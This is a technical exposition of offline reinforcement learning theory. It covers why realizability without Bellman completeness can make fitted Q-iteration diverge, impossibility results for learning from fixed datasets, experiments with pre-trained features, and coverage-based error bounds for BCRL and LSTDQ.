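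Amortila and colleagues prove an error bound with a coverage number that a learner can compute entirely from the data, the features and the starting distribution. This number estimates their feature-dynamics coverage, which tracks how mean features evolve under the best linear prediction. The bound does not need Bellman completeness, but it assumes that the target policy's value function is linear in the features. Merging road and verge violates the linearity assumption, since their true values under the policy that always goes straight are 10 and 0. The computed coverage number in this example is again 1.

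Steier recommends using density-ratio estimates and leverage scores (a regularised form of $\phi^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}\phi$) as proxies for the unknown coefficient, and requiring them to meet a threshold before deployment. If the features make uncovered states look covered, leverage scores will too, and so will density-ratio estimates built on those features. Steier's separate check for the features is to fit value functions to data from a random policy and test whether the Bellman errors on held-out data grow with the horizon. A random driver would reach the verge, so this check could expose the merged features, but an offline learner with only the expert's runs lacks the random-policy data the check requires.

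## Why features that fit the value function can still fail

In the cart example, the encoder merged road and verge, so no choice of weights could give them different values. Suppose a better encoder keeps them apart, and some choice of weights gives the target policy's Q-function exactly in every state. A learner may still be unable to find those weights from another policy's data. The data contains no values of that Q-function to fit, so the learner has to approach it through a series of intermediate estimates, which the features may be unable to express.

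### Realizability and Bellman completeness

Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of functions a learner can represent, such as all linear functions of its features. Realizability requires this set to contain the final answer, while Bellman completeness requires it to contain the Bellman update of each of its members:

$$Q^\pi \in \mathcal F \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \mathcal T^\pi f \in \mathcal F \;\text{ for every } f \in \mathcal F$$

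In supervised learning, ordinary least squares predicts accurately under any test distribution if the labels are linear in the features (realizability) and the training data cover every feature direction well (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020, *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*).

A reinforcement learner has no such labels. Fitted Q-iteration, the prototype of DQN and many other algorithms, makes its own. It starts from a guess $f_0$, and in each round $k$ it solves the regression

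$$f_k = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\; \mathbb E_D\left[\big(f(s,a) - r - \gamma f_{k-1}(s',\pi)\big)^2\right]$$

where $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the target policy's actions in the next state. The correct answer to this regression is $\mathcal T^\pi f_{k-1}$, not $Q^\pi$. If $\mathcal F$ doesn't contain it, the learner gets the closest available function, where "closest" depends on how often each state occurs in the data. The next round then builds on the error. Nobody knows in advance which functions will come up along the way, so the theory asks for completeness over the whole class.

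For a finite class, completeness implies realizability, because repeated updates never leave the class and converge on $Q^\pi$. Realizability does not imply completeness, and adding features to a complete class can make it incomplete. In one example with three states and no rewards, state 1 leads to state 2, and states 2 and 3 each lead back to themselves. With one constant feature, the learner can represent only constant functions. The Bellman update turns a constant $c$ into $\gamma c$, so the class is complete.

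Adding a second feature with values 1, 2 and 0 in the three states breaks completeness. This feature's update has values $2\gamma$, $2\gamma$ and 0. A combination of the two features has equal values in states 1 and 2 only if the second feature has zero weight, but then state 3 has that value too. The update is therefore outside the class. Both the original class and the larger one contain the true value function, which is zero everywhere, so the second feature doesn't improve the best possible fit. A third feature that lets the learner represent every function of the three states would restore completeness.

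*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) describes completeness as non-monotone because a richer class can violate it more severely. In supervised learning, a larger network's best achievable fit is no worse than a smaller one's, but in offline reinforcement learning, switching to the larger network may make a stable computation unstable. Choosing between networks is also harder. Jiang and Xie note that even when one of two candidate functions is exactly $Q^\pi$, the standard estimators cannot identify it without a further function class that contains both candidates' Bellman updates.

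They also describe a brute-force way to obtain completeness. If the true environment belongs to a known set $\mathcal M$ of candidates, the learner can add to $\mathcal F$ the update of every function under every candidate, and repeat this for about $H$ rounds, where $H$ is the effective horizon. Each round multiplies the size of the class by at most $|\mathcal M|+1$, so the logarithm of the size, which appears in the error bounds, grows by at most $H\log(|\mathcal M|+1)$ in total. But the result is an unstructured collection of functions, which is of little use to someone who wants to put a linear head on an encoder.

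### Two states are enough for divergence

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996 that fitted Q-iteration can diverge even with infinite data, exact optimisation and a single feature that can express the true values. Their example has two states and one action, so the value depends only on the state. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, and every reward is zero. The feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the learner predicts values of $w$ and $2w$ for some weight $w$. The true values are zero, so $w = 0$ represents them exactly.

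Let state 1 make up a share $p$ of the data. Both states lead to state 2, whose current estimate is $2w$, so the regression target is $2\gamma w$ in both. The new weight $w'$ minimises

$$p\,(w' - 2\gamma w)^2 + (1-p)\,(2w' - 2\gamma w)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w' = \gamma\,\frac{4-2p}{4-3p}\; w$$

The weight shrinks towards zero if this factor is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1. The factor equals 1 when $p = 4(1-\gamma)/(3-2\gamma)$, which is about 0.039 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

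| Share of state 1 in the data | Factor per update | Initial weight multiplied after 100 updates by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.992 | 0.47 |
| 0.04 | 1.0002 | 1.02 |
| 0.10 | 1.017 | 5.3 |
| 0.50 | 1.188 | 30 million |

*The discount factor is 0.99 throughout.*

A policy that starts in state 1 spends 1% of its discounted time there, so data drawn from its own occupancy give the first row, and the method converges. With data split evenly between the states, the estimate diverges, even though the split covers both states well and the concentrability coefficient is only $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$.

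The Bellman update of the function $(w, 2w)$ is $(2\gamma w, 2\gamma w)$, which has the same value in both states. The only function in the class with this property is zero, so completeness fails. With the data split evenly between the states, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w = 1$, the current values are $(1, 2)$, the target is $(1.98, 1.98)$, and the regression returns $(1.19, 2.38)$. This fit reduces the error in state 1 by overshooting the target in state 2. The value of state 2 determines the next target for both states, so the overshoot grows with each round.

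Jiang and Xie explain the failure as a mismatch between two ways of measuring size. The Bellman update shrinks the largest error over all states. The regression never increases the root-mean-square size over the data. Neither step has to respect the other's measure:

| | Values in the two states | Largest value | Root-mean-square on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | (1, 2) | 2 | 1.58 |
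| After the Bellman update | (1.98, 1.98) | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| After the regression | (1.19, 2.38) | 2.38 | 1.88 |

Each step reduces a different measure, but applying both steps together increases both measures. If the target policy leaves the data distribution unchanged from one time step to the next, the Bellman update also shrinks the root-mean-square, and the mismatch disappears. But an offline learner evaluating a new policy does not have such data.

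Another way to prevent divergence is to restrict the features. If each state-action pair belongs to exactly one group and the features only indicate the group, the regression takes averages within groups. An average never exceeds the largest value in it, so the regression cannot overshoot, and realizability alone prevents divergence. Aggregating states is therefore safer than using general linear features in this respect, although its error bounds need a different form of coverage.

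LSTDQ (least-squares temporal difference learning for Q-functions) skips the iteration and solves directly for the weights that a fitted update would leave unchanged. In the example, it solves $(4-3p)\,w = \gamma(4-2p)\,w$, and the only solution is $w = 0$ unless $p$ lies exactly on the boundary. Near the boundary the equation is almost degenerate, so sampling noise can cause large errors in the solution. Accordingly, the coverage number in the 2026 bound by Amortila and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, is about 600 at $p = 0.04$, near the boundary, and about 0.001 at $p = 0.5$. The data at $p = 0.5$ therefore suit LSTDQ, even though they make fitted Q-iteration diverge.

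### How errors grow from round to round

The same factor appears, as a matrix, for any linear features. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) derived it in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*. Suppose that $Q^\pi = \phi^\top\theta^*$, and let $\theta_t$ be the weights after round $t$. Let $\Phi$ be the table of features for the $N$ recorded state-action pairs, and $\bar\Phi$ the table for the pairs that follow them, with the target policy choosing the next action. The error then obeys

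$$\theta_t - \theta^* = \gamma L\,(\theta_{t-1} - \theta^*) + \eta, \qquad L = \hat\Lambda^{-1}\,\frac{\Phi^\top\bar\Phi}{N}, \qquad \hat\Lambda = \frac{\Phi^\top\Phi}{N} + \lambda I$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularisation. The vector $\eta$ contains sampling noise and the bias from regularisation, and it is the same in every round because the learner reuses its dataset. Unrolling the recursion over $T$ rounds gives

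$$\theta_T - \theta^* = (\gamma L)^T(\theta_0 - \theta^*) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(\gamma L)^{t-1}\eta$$

If repeated multiplication by $\gamma L$ shrinks vectors, the initial error fades and the noise adds up to a finite total. If it stretches vectors in some direction, any error in that direction grows geometrically, which is called error amplification. In the two-state example, $L$ is the number $(4-2p)/(4-3p)$.

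More data reduces the noise in $\eta$, but it does not shrink $L$ once $L$ has settled at its average. Stronger regularisation shrinks $L$. With an even split in the two-state example, any $\lambda$ above 0.47 stops the divergence without biasing the weight, because the true weight is zero. In general, the penalty biases the weights, and the recursion also carries that bias forward.

Wang and colleagues give two conditions that rule out error amplification. One is completeness, which lets the regression reproduce each Bellman update exactly, apart from noise. The largest prediction error then shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per round, as it would with a separate value for every state. If the data also cover all feature directions, a polynomial number of samples gives accurate values for every state-action pair.

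The other condition is a very mild distribution shift. Let $\Lambda$ be the feature covariance of the data and $\bar\Lambda$ that of the next pairs. The condition requires a constant $C$ such that

$$u^\top\bar\Lambda\,u \;\le\; C\,u^\top\Lambda\,u \;\text{ for every direction } u, \qquad C < \frac{1}{\gamma^2}$$

and it also requires the data to cover the starting states. Looking one step ahead can multiply the root-mean-square error by at most $\sqrt C$, discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$, and the regression does not increase it. The error therefore shrinks if $\gamma\sqrt C < 1$.

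With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit on $C$ is about 1.02, so no feature direction may be more than about 2% stronger one step ahead than it is in the data. Data drawn from the target policy's own discounted occupancy always qualify, because there $C$ is at most $1/\gamma$, or about 1.01. The limit leaves little room for other data distributions. The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the two-state example, it holds for $p$ below 0.027, while the iteration converges for $p$ up to 0.039.

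For problems with a fixed number of steps $H$, Wang, Foster and Kakade found a similar bound. Their bound on the squared error contains the product $C_1C_2\cdots C_H$ of the constants for each step. If the constant is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the product is almost 14,000.

A simulation by Wang and colleagues shows that the error can grow even without random rewards or transitions. They drew 100-dimensional features for each recorded state-action pair and its successor from a normal distribution, and set the rewards so that a linear Q-function fitted exactly. With 100 data points, the error grew exponentially over 100 rounds. With 200, it still grew exponentially, but much more slowly. The larger dataset is a fairer test because 100 random points in 100 dimensions almost always leave some direction nearly uncovered.

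### What no algorithm can do

Divergence is a fault of one algorithm, and LSTDQ gets the two-state example right. But several impossibility results, or lower bounds, show that no method can rely on realizability and good data alone, for particular meanings of "good data". Each result describes a family of environments that any learner would have to tell apart and shows that the data look nearly the same in all of them.

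Wang, Foster and Kakade assume that the Q-function of every policy is linear in $d$ known features, which is stronger than assuming realizability for one policy. The smallest eigenvalue of the data's feature covariance is $1/d$, the largest value possible for features of length at most 1. Even so, estimating a policy's value to within a constant error takes on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples, where $H$ is the horizon.

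The environment has $H$ levels, each with $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state. The data contain only ordinary states. One action leads from any ordinary state to the special state of the next level, and the features of these state-action pairs on each level are perpendicular unit vectors. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the unit vectors on its level, scaled to length 1. Because values are linear in the features, the special state's value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times the value of an ordinary state on the same level under that action. The ordinary state's value under that action equals the value of the next special state, so the factor applies again at every level.

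With $d = 8$ the factor is 2, which compounds to about a million over 20 levels. Only the last level's rewards vary in the data. They are 1 or −1, and their average is either zero or about one millionth. The value at the start is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. To tell the two cases apart, a learner has to detect that tiny difference in the average reward, which takes on the order of $4^{20}$, or a trillion, samples. With $H = 1$, the same assumptions describe ordinary regression, which is easy.

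Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020), in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*, found a much simpler case. State A leads to state B without reward, and state B leads to itself with an unknown reward $r$ per step. The features are $\gamma$ for A and 1 for B. The true values are $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$ and $r/(1-\gamma)$, so a single weight fits both, whatever $r$ is. The data contain only state A, so the feature covariance is $\gamma^2$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but the data contain no information about $r$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of A could be anything from 0 to 99, and even an infinite dataset would not narrow this range.

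Here $L = 1/\gamma$, so the factor $\gamma L$ in the recursion is exactly 1, and fitted Q-iteration never changes its initial weight. LSTDQ's failure is easy to detect, because its equation reduces to $0\cdot w = 0$, which every $w$ satisfies.

In both constructions, the data lack a state that matters, and a better choice of data would solve the problem in these small environments. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) lets a helper choose the data. The helper knows the whole family of possible environments but not which one is real, and can pick any state-action pairs. The learner observes the exact reward and transition probabilities at each pair, which amounts to infinite data there. The Q-function is again linear in $d$ features, yet some problems still require a number of pairs that grows roughly as $(1/(1-\gamma))^d$.

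The obstacle is that a Bellman equation does not reveal the value at the chosen pair. If the pair has features $\phi$ and its successor has features $\phi^+$, the equation is

$$(\phi - \gamma\phi^+)^\top\theta = r$$

so the learner measures $\theta$ along $\phi - \gamma\phi^+$, not along $\phi$. If the successor's component in some direction is $1/\gamma$ times as large as the pair's, the difference has no component in that direction, and the equation contains no information about it. This is how state A hides the reward of state B. Since no feature vector is longer than 1, a successor can cancel a direction in this way unless the chosen pair points almost exactly along it. In a space of many dimensions, a list of pairs fixed in advance will probably miss the right spot. An online learner can choose each query after seeing the last result, and Zanette shows that this makes some of these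 problems easy.

### Covering every reachable state is not enough either

One could blame the data even for Zanette's result, because no dataset can achieve a small concentrability coefficient in those environments. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability would be insufficient even with bounded concentrability. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. Their environments have two actions, and the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for all policies. The class $\mathcal F$ has only two functions, one of which is the Q-function of every policy. Any algorithm still needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ samples to find a near-optimal policy, where $S$ is the number of states. With infinitely many states, no number of samples is enough.

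The learner has one real decision, at the start. Action 1 pays a known amount. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden group within a large set of intermediate states. From the hidden group, the agent reaches a state X, which pays 1 per step, with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise a state Y, which pays nothing. The other intermediate states are unreachable. They lead to a state Z with probability $\beta$ and otherwise to Y. There are two cases:

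| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance $\alpha$ of reaching X from the group | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance $\beta$ of reaching Z from the other states | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Best first action | 1 | 2 |
| Share of all intermediate samples that lead to X, Y, Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |

The data contain samples from all the intermediate states, mixed together. As the last row shows, the overall frequencies are the same in both cases. To learn $\alpha$, a learner has to identify which states belong to the hidden group, which requires encountering the same intermediate state more than once. This rarely happens when there are many intermediate states. The reward at Z would reveal which case holds, but the data omit Z. This omission does not violate concentrability, because no policy can reach Z.

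Setting the reward at Z to $\alpha/\beta$ gives every intermediate state the same value within each case, so two functions suffice for the class, however many hidden groups are possible. A representation fitted to values therefore need not distinguish the hidden group from the rest, even though the best action depends on that distinction.

Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage: the data include states that no policy reaches, and these obscure the ones that matter. Data collected by real policies would not include such states. For that case they prove a second bound, in which the number of samples is at least proportional to

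$$\min\left\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\; 2^{C/32},\; 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right\}$$

where $C \ge 64$ bounds the concentrability coefficient. Here the data come from a mixture of policies, but they overrepresent states that are rare at the relevant time step. The bound excludes any guarantee that is polynomial in the coefficient and the horizon and independent of the number of states. For moderate coefficients it has little force. At $C = 64$ the middle term is only 4, and it takes a coefficient of about 640 to raise it to a million.

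| Lower bound | What the learner can express | What the data provide | Samples needed, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Foster and Kakade | Q-functions of all policies, linear in $d$ features | Ideal feature covariance, but some states missing | $(d/2)^H$ |
| Amortila, Jiang and Xie | Q-function, linear in one feature | Nearly ideal feature covariance, but one state missing | No number is enough |
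| Zanette | Q-function, linear in $d$ features | Best choice in advance, with exact feedback | Roughly $(1/(1-\gamma))^d$ |
| Foster and colleagues | Q-functions of all policies, in a class of two | Concentrability of at most 16 | $S^{1/3}$ |
| Foster and colleagues, data from policies | As above | Concentrability of at most $C$ | The minimum above |

These are worst cases, and each environment was built to be hard. They show that a guarantee needs some further assumption, not that a typical problem is this difficult. The random transitions in the last two rows are essential, for example. In a deterministic environment, realizability and concentrability do suffice, as Foster and colleagues point out. A learner can then minimise the squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and $r + \gamma f(s',\pi)$ directly. When transitions are random, that loss is

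$$\mathbb E_D\left[(f - \mathcal T^\pi f)^2\right] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb E_D\left[\mathrm{Var}\big(f(s',\pi)\mid s,a\big)\right]$$

and the second term favours functions that vary little between possible next states, whether or not they are right. Subtracting it requires either two independent next states from the same pair, which a recorded dataset seldom contains, or a class that can express the Bellman updates, which brings completeness back in.

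### Stronger coverage and whole trajectories

Xie and Jiang found in 2021 that realizability is enough if the coverage condition is stricter. They require

$$\frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{\rho(s')} \le C \quad\text{for all } s, a, s'$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the share of the next state $s'$ in the data. The condition applies to every transition, including those out of states that no policy reaches. It therefore excludes the construction by Foster and colleagues, where unreachable states lead to Z and the data omit Z. The price is high. In a deterministic environment, every state that follows another must make up at least $1/C$ of the data, so there can be at most $C$ of them.

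The algorithm relies on the stability of grouped features. Given two candidate Q-functions, it puts state-action pairs in the same group when each candidate assigns them nearly the same value. Functions that are constant within each group can then approximate both candidates. The learner can compute each candidate's Bellman update, average it within groups, and check which candidate is consistent with the result. The number of groups depends on the precision of the values, not on the number of states. With more than two candidates, the algorithm runs a tournament of pairwise comparisons, which is statistically sound but looks impractical for a neural network.

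When an algorithm merges states with equal values, the data must cover the merged environment, and good coverage of the real one does not ensure this. In the construction by Foster and colleagues, both candidate functions are constant over the intermediate states, so the algorithm merges all of those states into one. The merged state leads to Z with probability 3/8. As a result, action 2 reaches a state in the merged environment that the data do not contain, which it never does in the real environment.

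The lower bounds of Foster and colleagues also assume that the data are separate transitions. Whole trajectories contain more information, because they show which intermediate states followed the start. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári proved in 2024 that if the Q-function of every policy is linear in $d$ known features and concentrability is bounded, a polynomial number of trajectories is enough to find a nearly optimal policy, regardless of the number of states. They left open whether a computationally efficient algorithm can do this.

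Jia, Rakhlin, Sekhari and Wei showed a limit to this reply in the same year. They studied evaluating one policy with a function class that contains that policy's Q-function but not necessarily those of other policies. The amount of data needed can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the data consist of whole trajectories and concentrability is bounded. The two results are compatible because the positive one assumes linear Q-functions for all policies. Training an encoder to fit a single policy's values gives a designer no grounds for that assumption.

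### Experiments with pre-trained features

In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested whether amplification occurs with features from a trained network. They used six standard control tasks: CartPole, MountainCar, and the simulated robots Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. In each task they trained an agent online, then used its final policy as the target and the last hidden layer of its value network as the features. The agent's own value estimates came from a linear head on these features, so the features should come close to realizability for that policy.

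The researchers collected one million samples with the target policy and added data from either random behaviour or one of four weaker policies, without removing any of the original samples. Even in the most diluted dataset, a third of the data came from the target policy, so concentrability was roughly 3 at worst. They estimated the policy's values with fitted Q-iteration and with LSTDQ, which they call LSTD, and repeated everything five times. They chose the regularisation strength that gave the smallest true error, which an offline learner could not do.

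Adding data generally made the estimates worse. The table gives the root-mean-square error of LSTD over 100 states, with standard deviations:

| Samples from random behaviour | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 ± 1.1 | 13.9 ± 11.2 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 ± 3.8 | 32.7 ± 11.1 |
| 1 million | 13.2 ± 2.8 | 45.6 ± 17.1 |
| 2 million | 16.9 ± 2.8 | 67.8 ± 24.8 |

The average true values were about 321 in Hopper and 337 in Walker2d, so the Walker2d error rose from 4% to 20% of the average true value. Fitted Q-iteration was similarly sensitive, and its error sometimes grew exponentially from round to round when the data came from weaker policies. Random Fourier features, which are not trained, showed the same general pattern.

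The researchers also tested whether fitted Q-iteration could at least tell the target policy from the weaker policy that had supplied the extra data. For six tasks, with four weaker policies each, they compared the error in the target policy's estimated value with the true gap in value between the two policies. The error was smaller than the gap in only 5 of the 24 cases, four of them in HalfCheetah. The error exceeded 1,000 in nine cases, including all four in Ant.

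The count of failures overstates the problem somewhat. In two of the Hopper cases the supposedly weaker policy was slightly better on average, and in one Walker2d case the gap was only 5 points, or less than 2% of the typical value. But errors above 1,000 are clearly failures, and they occurred unpredictably. In CartPole, adding data from the second-best of the weaker policies produced an error above 1,000, while adding data from the two worst produced errors of 9 and 15.

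Wang and colleagues conclude that the features probably satisfy realizability approximately but not completeness, though the experiments test neither directly. The value network had learned to predict well in the states its own agent visited. Random behaviour leads to other states, and the network's last layer may be unable to express the target policy's values there, which would be a failure of realizability. The LSTD results suggest that repeated updates are not the only cause of error, because LSTD does not iterate and its error still rose. Either a nearly degenerate equation or features that fit the new states badly could explain that rise.

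The paper states that its findings do not show offline reinforcement learning to be impossible, and it cites successes in realistic settings. Its experiments evaluate a fixed policy. Most practical algorithms instead learn a policy and keep it close to the data, which is not an option when someone else has already chosen the policy. The paper also acknowledges that importance sampling would have worked well on its datasets because so much of the data came from the target policy. Deep reinforcement learning does not always produce runaway values either; the passive Atari agents strongly overestimated values in only a minority of games.

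The paper also criticises common benchmarks on the basis of these results. Many offline datasets record an agent's own online training, so they contain much behaviour close to the policies under test. Researchers also often tune their settings by running the policy in the real environment. In the paper's experiments, the regularisation strength made a large difference as soon as the data included random behaviour, and an offline learner would have had to guess the right value.

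## Guarantees for evaluating a fixed policy

Wang and colleagues used features from a value network trained for another purpose, and their estimates became inaccurate when other data was added. If the target policy is known in advance, a learner can instead train the encoder for that policy. The task is then off-policy evaluation, estimating the return of one fixed policy from data that other policies collected. A hospital might want such an estimate for a new treatment rule before any patient receives it. More can be proved in this setting than for a learner still searching for a good policy, because the features have to serve only one policy and the answer is a single number.

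### Training features to be Bellman complete

Completeness is a property of the features, so an encoder can be trained to have it. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation*, do this with a method they call BCRL. Its starting point is a simpler way of writing the condition. As stated, completeness concerns every linear function of the features at once. Suppose, however, that there are a vector $w_r$ and a matrix $M$ with

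$$r(s,a) = w_r^\top\phi(s,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma\,\mathbb E\left[\phi(s',\pi)\right] = M\phi(s,a)$$

where $\phi(s',\pi)$ is the average feature vector over the target policy's actions in the next state. The Bellman update of any function $w^\top\phi$ is then $(w_r + M^\top w)^\top\phi$, which is linear in the features again. The converse also holds. Updating the zero function shows that the reward must be linear, and updating each single feature gives one row of $M$. Two linear regressions therefore replace a condition on infinitely many functions, and their combined error is the training loss:

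$$\min_\phi\;\min_{w_r,\,M}\;\mathbb E_D\left[\lVert M\phi(s,a) - \gamma\phi(s',\pi)\rVert^2 + \left(w_r^\top\phi(s,a) - r\right)^2\right]$$

In the two-state example where fitted Q-iteration diverged, the feature was 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. With the data split evenly between the states and $\gamma = 0.99$, the best $M$ for that feature is 1.188, the same factor by which the estimate grew each round, and the loss is 0.39. A constant feature has $M = 0.99$ and a loss of zero. Chang and colleagues also keep the norm of $M$ below 1, which prevents the estimate from growing this way.

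Shrinking the features lowers the loss without improving the representation. In this example, dividing the feature by 100 divides the loss by 10,000, although the learner can still express exactly the same functions. BCRL prevents this by requiring the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance $\mathbb E_D[\phi\phi^\top]$ to be at least $\beta/2$. This also ensures that every feature direction is well represented in the data, which the second-stage regression requires anyway. The number $\beta$ comes from the main assumption, that at least one encoder in the candidate class is exactly complete and has a feature covariance whose smallest eigenvalue is at least $\beta$. The assumption does not restrict the other candidates.

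Random transitions cause the same problem as in the previous section, because the loss also penalises unpredictable next features. The correction is to subtract the smallest error that any function in a second class, $\mathcal G$, can achieve when predicting the next features. $\mathcal G$ must contain the expected next features of every candidate encoder. This requirement is itself close to a completeness assumption, though $\mathcal G$ can be much larger than the class of encoders.

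The algorithm splits the data in half and trains the encoder on the first half. It then uses the second half to run $K$ rounds of least-squares policy evaluation (LSPE), which is fitted Q-iteration with a linear head. The second half must be data the encoder wasn't trained on, because the analysis of the regression treats the features as fixed in advance.

With $N$ transitions in each half, rewards of at most 1 in absolute value, and $N$ large enough, the estimated return satisfies the following bound with probability at least $1-2\delta$:

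$$\lvert \hat J - J(\pi)\rvert \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^{K/2}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{4\sqrt{C_\pi}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\hat\varepsilon \;+\; \frac{960\,(1+W)\,d\,\log N\,\sqrt{\log(10/\delta)}}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{\beta N}}$$

The first term is the error from stopping after $K$ rounds. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reducing this term to 1 takes about 920 rounds. In the middle term, $\hat\varepsilon$ measures how far the learned features are from complete on the data. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ and depends on the number of candidate encoders only through its logarithm. The last term is sampling error in the regressions, where $W$ limits the length of the weight vector.

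The constants are far too large for practical use. With ten features, the best possible covariance ($\beta = 0.1$), $W = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it takes about $4\times10^{19}$ transitions to bring the last term down to 10, for returns of at most 100. The theorem does establish that the required number of transitions grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the horizon.

The middle term still contains $C_\pi$, the largest density ratio between the target policy and the data. Training can make the features nearly complete where there are data, and the ratio accounts for how much larger the remaining error could be in the states the target policy visits. Chang and colleagues remark that the term vanishes if completeness is exact, even when the ratio is infinite. But completeness must then also be exact in the target policy's states, which we cannot verify from the loss.

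The cart shows the difference. Let the encoder give going straight the vector $(0.4, 0)$ on both road and verge, and give both actions at the junction $(0, 1)$. For the policy that always goes straight, the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.36 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

fits the expert's data perfectly, and so does a linear reward. The loss is zero, the norm of $M$ is 0.97, and the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance is 0.1. BCRL would accept these features and predict a return of 9, while the true return is 0. The theorem is not wrong here, since $C_\pi$ is infinite and the bound is empty, but nothing the learner can compute from the expert's data would raise the alarm.

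### Evaluation from images

Chang and colleagues tested BCRL on four simulated control tasks in which the learner sees only camera images. The behaviour policy in each task was much worse than the target policy:

| Task | Target policy's return | Behaviour policy's return |
|---|---|---|
| Finger Turn Hard | 927 | 226 |
| Cheetah Run | 758 | 192 |
| Quadruped Walk | 873 | 236 |
| Humanoid Stand | 827 | 277 |

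Each dataset had 100,000 transitions, or about 200 episodes, and the encoder produced 512 features. The implementation replaced the eigenvalue constraint with an objective term favoring a large determinant of the covariance, which pushes all the eigenvalues up. The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds.

In the first comparison, BCRL's features with a linear head on top gave more accurate estimates than those of CURL and SPR, two methods designed for agents that learn online. CURL trains features to recognise different crops of the same image, and SPR trains them to predict their own future values. In some tasks the error with CURL or SPR features grew exponentially over the rounds of LSPE, which never happened with BCRL.

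Poor coverage could have caused this, so the researchers added 100,000 transitions from the target policy, which limits the density ratio to 2. They also dropped the determinant term for this test. Evaluation with CURL and SPR features still diverged. This is better evidence about completeness than Wang and colleagues could offer, because it compares a method that trains for completeness with methods that don't, on the same well-covered data, though the methods also differ in other ways.

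Each ablation covers a single task. Without the determinant term, BCRL's features for Cheetah Run had a much more uneven covariance and gave worse estimates. Removing the completeness loss made estimates for Finger Turn Hard worse, so good coverage of feature directions was not enough on that task.

BCRL compares less well with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which runs the same iteration as LSPE but trains a whole network in each round. In theory BCRL has the advantage, because it needs only one of the candidate encoders to be complete, whereas FQE needs the class to contain the Bellman update of every function that any candidate can express. Yet in the main experiment BCRL was only competitive with FQE, both in its error and in ranking four target policies of different quality. It beat FQE when the task was to estimate values at every step of the target policy's runs, not just at the start.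 The conference slides for *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* also list Humanoid Stand as leaving room for improvement.

### What LSTDQ needs when completeness fails

LSTDQ, which does not iterate, can manage without completeness. It looks for weights at which the Bellman error is uncorrelated with every feature over the data, which gives $d$ linear equations:

$$A\theta = b, \qquad A = \mathbb E_D\left[\phi\,(\phi - \gamma\phi')^\top\right], \qquad b = \mathbb E_D[\phi\, r]$$

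Here $\phi'$ is the feature vector of the next state and the target policy's action there. If $Q^\pi = \phi^\top\theta^*$, then $\theta^*$ solves these equations, because the Bellman error of the true Q-function has mean zero at every state-action pair. If $A$ is also invertible, $\theta^*$ is the only solution, so LSTDQ recovers it exactly with infinite data. With finite data, the error depends largely on how close $A$ is to being non-invertible.

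The obvious measure is $1/\sigma_{\min}(A)$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. Amortila and colleagues (2026) list its flaws. Doubling all the features quadruples $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ without changing the problem. The measure also ignores where runs start, so it can be large because of a direction that doesn't affect the return. Finally, nobody had a good account of when the measure is small, except when the data is drawn from the target policy itself.

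A better measure comes from following the noise. Let $\phi_0$ be the mean feature vector at the start of a run under the target policy, and mark quantities estimated from $n$ transitions with hats. The error in the return is

$$\phi_0^\top(\theta^* - \hat\theta) = \phi_0^\top \hat A^{-1}\left(\hat A\theta^* - \hat b\right), \qquad \hat A\theta^* - \hat b = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_i\,\epsilon_i$$

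where $\epsilon_i = Q^\pi(s_i,a_i) - r_i - \gamma Q^\pi(s_i',a_i')$ is noise with mean zero. The covariance of this average is at most of order $V_{\max}^2\Sigma_D/n$. The inverse of $A$ then stretches the noise, but only the component along $\phi_0$ reaches the answer. Amortila and colleagues define feature-dynamics coverage as the resulting factor, with a normalising constant:

$$C^\pi_\phi = (1-\gamma)^2\,\phi_0^\top A^{-1}\,\Sigma_D\,A^{-\top}\phi_0$$

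They prove that, with probability $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$\lvert \hat J - J(\pi)\rvert \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi_\phi\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

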